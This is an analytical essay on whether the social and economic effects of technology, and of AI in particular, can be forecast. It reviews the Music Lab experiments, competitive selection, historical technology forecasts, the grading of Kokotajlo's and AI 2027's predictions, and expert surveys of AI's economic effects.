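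Quality still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

### Why copying limits prediction

Nothing distinguished the eight worlds at the start, so a forecaster would have had to make the same prediction for all of them. If a song took 10% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, any single prediction would miss by at least four percentage points on average. Further study of the songs or the audience would not have helped, which is why Salganik and colleagues call the unpredictability "inherent". Someone who knew every visitor's tastes and order of arrival might in theory have worked out each result, but no record of these existed before the visitors arrived.

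A standard model from probability theory shows how copying makes outcomes hard to predict. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats the process. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but at the start every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, even to someone who knows the rules. The early draws largely determine the final share, so a forecaster who waits for them can do quite well. If 70% of the balls are red after 100 draws, the final share will very probably be between 61% and 79%.

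Some outcomes in Music Lab were still predictable. In every world with download counts, a few songs took an unusually large share of the downloads. Copying made this pattern more predictable, but it also made it harder to predict which songs would succeed.

The evidence that copying causes some unpredictability is better than the evidence that stronger copying causes more. The second experiment put popular songs at the top of the page, where they were easier to find, so convenience may explain part of the increase in unpredictability. The audience also changed, from 36% female to 74%, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Neither problem affects the randomized comparison within each experiment.

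It is less clear how far the result extends beyond free songs. At least half the participants listened to no more than one song, and people usually choose a career or a spouse more carefully. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and media attention. But a company that could promote the same song in every world might make its success more predictable. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up by Salganik and Watts, tested the effect of false popularity by reversing the rankings in a market with 12,207 participants. Most songs given false popularity or unpopularity kept it, though the very best recovered in the long run.

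Political opinions can behave in a similar way. Michael Macy and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization*, asked Americans in parallel groups about unfamiliar issues. When participants could see which party's supporters had favored a position so far, the party that backed it in one group could oppose it in another, depending on who answered early. People copied their own party and avoided the other party's positions, so a shared identity gave a few early answers more influence.

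### Competition as a source of predictability

A song can succeed because other people chose it, but popularity cannot rescue a bankrupt firm or a defeated army. *On Technological Determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, builds a theory on this kind of constraint. Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology, and scholars mostly use the term as a criticism. Dafoe defends a limited version in which economic and military competition pushes societies along similar paths.

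The process works by selection. Firms and states try different ways of using a technology, and those with more effective methods gain customers, wealth or territory. Their rivals copy them or decline. Eventually the effective method is nearly universal, even if nobody planned it and most people dislike it. Individuals can still reject the method, but those who do lose their influence.

Dafoe adds that the answer depends on scale. A historian studying one factory over five years will find managers and workers arguing about how to use a machine, with no fixed result. Someone comparing whole economies over a century may find that nearly all ended up using it. Bostrom makes a related point about time, giving the example of a traveler who could be anywhere an hour into her journey but will certainly have arrived after five hours.

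Selection supports a useful forecast only when the advantage is large, because a small advantage takes so long to spread that a law, a war or a better invention will probably intervene first. Suppose a cheaper method accounts for 1% of an industry's output. If the ratio of its output to everyone else's grows by 30% a year, the method will reach half the market in about 18 years. If the ratio grows by only 3% a year, this will take about 155 years.

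*Technological Change and the International System* (2021), which covers two centuries, finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more states, because competition between them is stronger. Competitive pressure to adopt technology therefore varies, and a forecaster has to predict the pressure as well as its effects. Japan's Tokugawa rulers faced little foreign threat for two centuries and let their firearms fall far behind Europe's. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army within a few decades and was able to keep its emperor while doing so.

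A treaty or a law that binds all rivals can also remove the pressure, and whether one passes may depend on a handful of leaders.

Selection is hardest to use for distant forecasts because technology can change what people want. In *Technological revolutions*, Bostrom (2007) lists the unpredictability of long-term effects among the main obstacles to judging a new technology, and adds that technological revolutions reshape culture and perhaps human nature. A firm that survives by pleasing today's customers may face customers with different tastes once the technology has spread.

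Bostrom's *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) uses the printing press as an example. Gutenberg printed Bibles, and his invention helped bring about the Reformation, the scientific revolution and mass literacy. A few hundred years later, publishers used an improved version to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*. Anybody who watched a press at work could have guessed that books would become cheaper, but it was much harder to guess what people would then print, read and believe. A few striking cases like this one cannot show how often long-range predictions fail.

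### A hypothesis to test

These arguments suggest that we can foresee outcomes under strong selection pressure, but not those that depend on imitation, identity or a few people's choices. Competition alone does not make an outcome foreseeable, since the music business is fiercely competitive and its hits are still hard to predict. The winner must also succeed for a reason that does not depend on what others choose, such as a lower cost.

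Outcomes that depend on a few decision-makers are hard to predict because individual quirks do not average out. If a million people each have a 60% chance of switching to an AI accountant, and decide independently, the share who switch will almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of 60%. If nine judges, also deciding independently, each have a 60% chance of voting to allow AI accountants, a forecast that the court will allow them will be wrong about 27% of the time. When people copy one another, even the choices of a million people become harder to predict, because a few early choices influence all the others.

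The hypothesis does not match the division between practical and emotional effects. Each has examples of both kinds:

| | Practical | Emotional and cultural |
|---|---|---|
| Strong selection | Routine bookkeeping becomes cheaper | Companion chatbots become more flattering if flattery keeps customers |
| Imitation, identity or a few choices | One company's software becomes the standard | One political party becomes the anti-AI party |

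If the hypothesis is right, forecasters should do better on outcomes in the top row than on those in the bottom row. If practical effects are easier to foresee, forecasters should do better on the left column than the right in both rows.

A fair test requires judging how strong selection is before the result is known. Otherwise, anyone could explain a correct forecast by saying selection must have been strong. Useful signs of its strength include the cost difference between methods, the number of independent competitors and how quickly those with higher costs go out of business. Forecasts also have to beat a baseline, which is hard for opinions that barely change.

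The hypothesis would be weakened if forecasts for highly competitive industries got even the direction of prices or adoption wrong as often as simple baselines did, or if firms or countries rejected a much more effective practice and prospered for decades beside rivals that used it. It would also be weakened if forecasters repeatedly identified cultural winners or new party divisions before any early results were available. Finally, societies with little contact might develop the same feelings about the same machines without competitive pressure to do so, which would suggest that shared human psychology can make emotional outcomes foreseeable too.

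## How earlier predictions turned out

Americans who wrote about the future between 1890 and 1940 predicted new technology significantly more accurately than its effects on society. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared their predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Accuracy was at best weakly linked to general technical knowledge and was not linked to knowledge of the particular field.

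Wise's result suggests that consequences are harder to predict than capabilities. It does not show that emotional consequences are harder to predict than practical ones, because cheaper travel and looser family ties would both count as effects of the car. Predictions about inventions are also easier to score, since two people can usually agree on whether television exists but may not agree on whether it has brought families closer together.

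### Inventions and what people did with them

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Eight reviewers in Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications met that standard, but no other field did better than 50%. Albright attributes the difference to a steady trend in computing. Each fall in cost let more people experiment, which lowered the cost again, so a forecaster could extend the trend for 33 years and still be roughly right. Muehlhauser, who later reviewed Kahn and Wiener's book for Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), considered Albright's method reasonable.

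Other trends stopped. Kay (1998) pointed out in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone writing in 1966 who extended the recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicine and lifestyles would have expected far more change than occurred. Some forecasts failed because nobody wanted the product. Kay wrote that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but that people did not want them. Self-checkout machines have since spread through supermarkets, so judgments about what people don't want can also become outdated.

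In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected predictions made about the telephone in its first decades. The best forecasters understood the technology and worked out who would pay for it. In 1878, when most telephones linked two fixed points, Alexander Graham Bell described to investors a network that would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office. Bell had an advantage over most forecasters because his company could build the network he described. The telephone's effect on cities was harder to predict. It made skyscrapers practical, since offices no longer needed messengers running up and down, but it also let businesses and families move to the suburbs. Someone who had predicted either denser or more scattered cities could have claimed to be right.

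### Social scientists against simple baselines

Unlike the studies above, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) compared forecasters with a baseline. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, ran the study. The forecasts were mostly about feelings and opinions in the United States: life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, support for political parties, polarization, and racial and gender bias. The organizers gave 86 teams of researchers the past data for each measure and asked for monthly forecasts for the year from May 2020. Six months later they ran a second round, in which 120 teams could use the newer data.

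The baselines were very simple: the historical average, the latest value with random changes, and a straight-line trend. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these methods, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had published on the subject, drew on several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. The pandemic made the year unusual, but it affected the baselines as well.

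Forecasters have also failed to beat simple baselines on technical subjects. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity. The 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers cover AI test scores, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin, but did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

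This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or numbers that change slowly, and a forecast of no change does well on both. Where things did change, forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

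### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly. In 2025, an outside grader picked out 35 claims about the story's first three years and scored them.

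| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader's printed totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, do not match the yearly figures. Based on the yearly figures, the share of correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Some technical claims were very precise. For example, Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 calculations, and in June 2024 Epoch AI's central estimate for the largest run to date was exactly that figure.

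The grader's impression from skimming the list was that specific technical claims were more accurate than claims about society, but the grader never counted the two kinds separately. The exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario.

Vague claims were especially hard to grade. Kokotajlo had predicted that excitement about AI would begin to fade in 2024 because chatbots had already won over most of the people who enjoyed them. The grader ranked this among the least accurate claims, but a reader replied that it was completely right. Neither could settle the disagreement, because Kokotajlo had not said how to measure excitement.

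Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself in a 2026 interview with the magazine editor Clara Collier. According to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he foresaw the main technical steps and roughly when they would come: chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and developers would then combine several models into teams, which he called "bureaucracies". He attributed this to asking what the obvious next step was, and said he was lucky with the exact years.

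Kokotajlo's biggest miss was about propaganda. In the essay, political groups train AI to change people's opinions, using each reader's reactions to improve the next message. By 2026 in this scenario, the internet has split into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, and a religious coalition has its own email, payment system and social network. But Elon Musk bought Twitter, and many left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo thinks he extended a trend that then reversed. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to favor the left in their moderation. He expected them to use AI to moderate more effectively, and expected conservatives to leave. Instead, companies moderated less, and some began to support Donald Trump.

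Even this miss is hard to score. Kokotajlo told Collier that he can't tell whether the amount of AI propaganda is negligible or as large as he had predicted, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He is more certain that the internet did not split up as he had described.

Kokotajlo underestimated the number of chatbot users. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. Other practical forecasts were too optimistic. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but nearly all of them opened late and the shortage got worse. He also expected AI assistants to play video games with their users. Models could have learned to do this, but Kokotajlo says he should have calculated that processing live video costs a lot and the feature would earn little.

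Kokotajlo's most unusual forecast was about what chatbots would say about themselves. He expected that companies would first train them to deny having feelings, that users would find this boring, and that competition would then lead to chatbots with more interesting answers. In October 2023 he changed his mind, reasoning that the few companies with the best models faced so little competition that they could keep the denials. By 2026, Anthropic had written a long document to shape its chatbot Claude's character and did not want to force it to deny having feelings, while OpenAI presented its models more as tools. Kokotajlo calls his original forecast partly right. Collier doubts that customers had much influence, since Anthropic seems to have acted on its own beliefs and earns most of its money from businesses. If Collier is right, Kokotajlo predicted part of the outcome for the wrong reason,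 and his reasoning would be a poor guide to what companies do next.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others published another scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. *AI 2027* contains many more numbers than the 2021 essay, which makes it easier to check.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the first part of its own scenario. For each quantitative prediction, it calculated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means that a change took twice as long as predicted. The overall pace was about 0.65. At that pace, an event predicted for a year after publication would take about 18 months.

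The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

The overall figure depends on choices that the graders made after seeing the results. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of the 15 would have given 0.75, and the median was 0.84. They had also published a graph containing an error. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a corrected version of their model. The AI Futures Project disclosed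 all of this, so readers can choose another method.

Most of the scenario's descriptive claims were on schedule, according to the same grading. One was that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and that many companies would find uses for them anyway. This was broadly true, but it would have been hard to prove false. A riskier claim was that chatbots would no longer produce unprovoked incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The graders could not decide whether this counted, because users had provoked some of the behavior.

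By mid-2026, the same forecasters put the pace at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's. They had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise does not necessarily mean AI had sped up relative to the scenario. They rated as very accurate the scenario's account of early 2026, when AI was to automate much of coding. The next part, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority, had not happened.

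Their largest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI. They expected the survey figure they had chosen to track it to rise, but it did not. They suspected that the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them a much bigger topic than a year before. A reader objected that this impression came from the sort of people they knew. One of the forecasters also suggested that public attention should perhaps never have counted toward their score, because it does not affect how fast AI improves. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict when AI will reach some level of ability, but leaving out their worst social forecast would also have raised their score.

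That review came too early to check some of the scenario's claims about society. These include a 10,000-person anti-AI protest in Washington at the end of 2026 and a 30% rise in the stock market over that year. Both are easy to check, unlike a claim that excitement will fade.

### How far capability forecasts missed

In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high school history essay. Scott Alexander, a writer who later worked on *AI 2027*, checked the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that the experts put six milestones too early and six too late, which is what unbiased forecasters would do. They correctly predicted that AI would write the history essay in 2023.

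Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the experts did badly. AI reached nine of the milestones sooner than they expected and none later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. They expected that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had reached that standard in 2019. Three months after the survey ended, ChatGPT passed five milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

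Alexander suspects that the first survey's accuracy was partly luck. People may give a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the date. If "about seven years" sounds right, someone asked in 2016 will answer 2023, and someone asked in 2022 will answer 2029. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, as expected if people had a fixed date in mind, and six years, as expected if they had a fixed delay in mind. Wording also mattered a great deal. The 2016 experts gave a median of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when Grace asked about every occupation.

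The errors were largest in mathematics. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares this estimate with OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, about 28 years earlier, of an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd, a writer who expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

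LEAP's panelists made similar errors over much shorter periods. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, rather than in five years.

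As a member of the panel, Todd forecast some of the same numbers, and he explains two of his mistakes. First, he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, because he did not know whether the faster one would last. Second, he thought in percentage points when scores were growing exponentially. If a score doubles from 5% to 10% in a year, adding the same amount again gives 15%, while doubling it again gives 20%. Both extend the trend, so a trend baseline depends on the forecaster's choice of scale, and on a fast-moving measure that choice can matter more than anything else the forecaster knows.

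Todd found that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about the pace of progress, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI has mostly advanced faster than the typical expert forecast but more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

### Revenue, work and public concern

A survey of predictions for 2025 allows the most direct comparison between technical and social forecasts of AI. The newsletter AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about the risks of AI, and asked them to predict five benchmark scores, the revenue of AI companies and the level of public concern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The last two columns of the table compare the median forecast with a baseline of no change.

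| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast missed by | No change missed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 38.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 25.9 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
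| RE-Bench (AI research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

Public concern is the only measure on which the forecasters would have done better by predicting no change. Some of them answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the starting scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench. Even measured from those higher scores, the forecasts were more accurate than a prediction of no change, though only slightly on SWE-bench.

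A baseline of no change was easy to beat because revenue was growing several-fold each year. Many of the forecasters seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, close to their median, so they did little better than a trend baseline. The starting figure for OpenAI was also several months old. Epoch AI calculates that tripling up-to-date figures would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low because revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

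The one question about public feeling is limited evidence. Respondents may have picked 2% because it is a round number that sounds small. They also thought about the dangers of AI a great deal, with three quarters giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, and they may have expected others to start thinking about it too. *AI 2027* made the same error, but Lifland and others helped to produce both the scenario and the analysis of the survey, and the forecasters came from similar circles, so this may be the same mistake counted twice.

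AI companies' revenue kept exceeding forecasts in 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may have been too high, though revenue was still within the range he had given.

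LEAP also asked experts what share of US work hours would involve help from generative AI. The listing *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives their median forecast for 2025 as 4%. The share had been about 4.1% in November 2024, so they were in effect predicting no change, but it rose to 5.7%. They were forecasting a practical outcome only months away in a field they knew well. They also predicted that the share would grow in later years, but those forecasts can't be checked yet.

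Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. He had written in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. These forecasts were more accurate than a prediction of mass unemployment would have been, but they match the baseline of assuming no change, so they can't show that the forecasters had any skill beyond making that assumption.

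Todd's review has the usual weakness of self-grading, since he chose which forecasts to revisit. He had also argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing company hype, so the finding that nearly everyone was too cautious supports his side. But most of the forecasts he reports are numbers written down in advance, and he includes his own misses.

### Whether practical effects were easier to predict

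Correctly predicting AI's benchmark scores does not guarantee correctly predicting its effects on the economy, which come later. People who ask how earlier predictions turned out often treat capability and practical effects as the same thing. Wise and the grader of Kokotajlo's essay both compared forecasts about technology with forecasts about society, but neither compared forecasts about prices and jobs with forecasts about feelings and beliefs.

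Forecasters can be wrong about AI's capabilities and still be right about its social effects. AI researchers were off by decades about mathematics, yet the common expectation of little change in employment held. Someone who had known in 2024 how good AI would be at mathematics by 2026 might have wrongly predicted an upheaval in office work by then. Some forecasters may have been right about jobs because they underestimated both what AI would be able to do and how long firms would take to use it, and the two mistakes canceled out. If so, their success gives little reason to trust their predictions about a time when AI can do much more.

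Forecasters usually got the direction right for practical outcomes that changed. Most people expected revenue and chatbot use to rise, but both rose much more than they expected. There were exceptions, including the chip factories and the LEAP question on working hours. The record for emotional and cultural outcomes looks worse. Nobody can clearly find the predicted wave of propaganda, and the predicted rise in public concern mostly did not happen. But this record consists of a handful of claims, several of which had no agreed measure. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did better on benchmarks partly because they had better data to extrapolate. Companies report revenue because investors want it, but nobody publishes monthly figures on how much people resent chatbots.

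Better data alone would not necessarily close the gap. The Forecasting Collaborative gave social scientists good data on feelings and attitudes, and they still did no better than a straight line, which was often quite accurate because attitudes change slowly. Likewise, in the survey about 2025, a person who assumed that nothing would change would have been almost exactly right about public concern but wrong about revenue by a factor of more than six. In that sense, concern was easier to predict than revenue. The forecasters misjudged public concern because they expected people to react to AI as strongly as they did themselves.

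This advantage lasts only as long as attitudes don't change. A no-change forecast misses any sudden shift in opinion, which is what a government or company would most want to know about. Kokotajlo's experience suggests that extending a trend has the same problem, since the political leanings of technology companies reversed within a few years.

His successes and failures partly fit the hypothesis that strong competition makes outcomes foreseeable. Developers had to copy any method that made models more capable, and he predicted those methods well. The split in the internet depended on the choices of a few owners, one of whom bought a social network. The chip factories fit less well. Competition to build them was intense, but he got the timing wrong because construction took longer than he had assumed. These cases are not a fair test of the hypothesis, because nobody rated the strength of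 competition in any of them before the results came in.

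## What forecasters expect if AI reaches human level

Economists who assume that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030 predict faster growth, fewer people working and more concentrated wealth, though mostly on a scale the United States has seen before. These forecasts are for 2030 and 2050, so nobody can check their accuracy yet. For now, they show what informed people expect and where they disagree.

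### Three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished it, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and continent. This lowered the economists' median forecast of the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, from 58% to 55%.

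All the forecasters predicted the state of the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go wherever human drivers can.

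In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. No freelance programmer, paralegal, bookkeeper or call-center worker can outperform it. A single AI agent can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the movie contract, while other agents run the publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can find their way around any home in the world, make the local hot drink, wash the dishes and fix the plumbing.

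An ability counts only if AI is at least as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay. The rapid scenario is therefore more demanding than LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work and allows five times the human cost. But the scenario describes only what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that laws, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance of being the best match for 2030, against 47% for the moderate one and 39% for the slow one.

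### Growth, work and wealth

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. "Overall" means taking everything into account, including their doubts about how fast AI will improve.

| | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labor force | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
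| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labor's share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

Labor's share of income falls, as the task model predicts for automation, but stays well above zero. Unemployment in the rapid scenario is only 6% in 2050. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can stay low while millions give up looking. Even with slow AI progress, the economists expect labor force participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050, largely because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues attribute the further drop to 55% under rapid progress, about 10 million people, to AI. They caution that worlds with slow and rapid progress may differ in other ways too.

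Most of these figures have precedents. American growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. Labor force participation of 55%, however, would be lower than any figure since the monthly series began in 1948. The annual rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

People working in AI expected faster economic growth than economists did. Their median forecast for 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, was 5.3% a year, compared with 4% for superforecasters and 4.5% for the public. No group's median was close to the 30% a year that some researchers consider possible.

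Many economists said they expected only modest effects because adoption would be slow, as it was with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also thought trade wars, an aging population and shortages of energy and chips would offset some of the gains. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey may also have drawn answers toward past trends by showing a graph of past data with each question. Extending the trend has predicted employment well so far, but machines have never been able to outdo every programmer and paralegal.

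Some of the economists' answers are hard to reconcile with the scenario. Under rapid progress, they expected industries such as finance, information and professional services to employ about 20% of the labor force in 2050, the same as today, and construction, manufacturing and mining to shrink from 13% to 8%. When they ranked occupations by expected job growth to 2030, their rankings showed no relationship to a common measure of how much of each occupation's work language models can speed up. Each economist ranked only ten of 43 groups of occupations, so the rankings are weak evidence. The answers may mean that the economists expected firms to leave capable AI unused, or that they found a world with such AI hard to imagine.

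The economists were also unsure of their own forecasts. For growth in 2050 under rapid progress, the median economist gave a range of 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance that growth would be lower and a 10% chance that it would be higher. For labor force participation, the range was 45.5% to 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study. Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' forecasts into one distribution, which implies about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force.

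### What the experts disagree about

Two economists may predict different growth rates because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what the same AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagreed mainly about the speed of AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, which is the average squared distance from their mean.

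In an invented example of the method, Ana and Ben both think slow and rapid progress are equally likely. Ana expects 66% of adults to be in the labor force under slow progress and 64% under rapid progress. Ben expects 58% and 50%. Their forecasts average 62% under slow progress and 57% under rapid, or 59.5% overall. Each scenario's average is 2.5 points from the overall average, so the variance between scenarios is 2.5², or 6.25.

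Under slow progress, Ana and Ben are each 4 points from their average, which gives a variance of 16. Under rapid progress, they are each 7 points away, which gives 49. The average of these variances is 32.5, and adding the variance of 6.25 between scenarios gives a total of 38.75. The difference between scenarios therefore accounts for 16% of the total. If Ana and Ben learned how fast AI would improve, most of their disagreement would remain.

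Real forecasters are also unsure of their own numbers and give the scenarios different probabilities, so Karger and colleagues divided the variance into four parts. These are the results for the economists:

| Source of variance | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
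| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The choice of scenario accounts for 5.1% of the variance in forecasts of 2030 growth (the rounded figures in the table add up to 5.2%). Disagreement about AI's effects contributes about 50 times as much to the variance as disagreement about its pace.

The economists still disagree about the pace of AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Their disagreement has little effect on the growth forecasts because most of them think the pace makes only a modest difference to growth. Karger and colleagues' appendix describes two imaginary forecasters who expect growth of 6% and 8% under rapid progress, but only about 2% otherwise. There, the scenario accounts for 89% of the variance.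 Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect explosive growth, few of whom took part in this survey.

The method also has a flaw that favors the result. Karger and colleagues had asked for ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, so they had to treat the slow and moderate scenarios as one. If one economist expects slow progress and another moderate, the calculation counts this as a disagreement about AI's effects. However, the economists' median growth forecasts for these two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so a rough calculation suggests correcting the flaw would move about 2% of the variance. Respondents may also have pictured different machines when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues doubt this happened often, because the written explanations suggest most people who departed from the text did so in the same way, assuming slower progress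 in robotics.

A shorter version of the survey, which LEAP ran in February 2026, supports their conclusion. LEAP's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the main study's figure, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%.

The economists would be less certain about growth if they knew that rapid progress was coming. The standard deviation of their combined forecasts for 2030 is 1.5 points overall and 2 points in the rapid scenario. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore do little by themselves to help predict its economic effects.

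### Companions, relationships and satisfaction

Life satisfaction is the only one of the 15 long-term outcomes in Karger and colleagues' survey that concerns how people feel. A 2026 review of methods for forecasting AI similarly found that most are aimed at capabilities and few at social change. LEAP covers people's feelings more fully.

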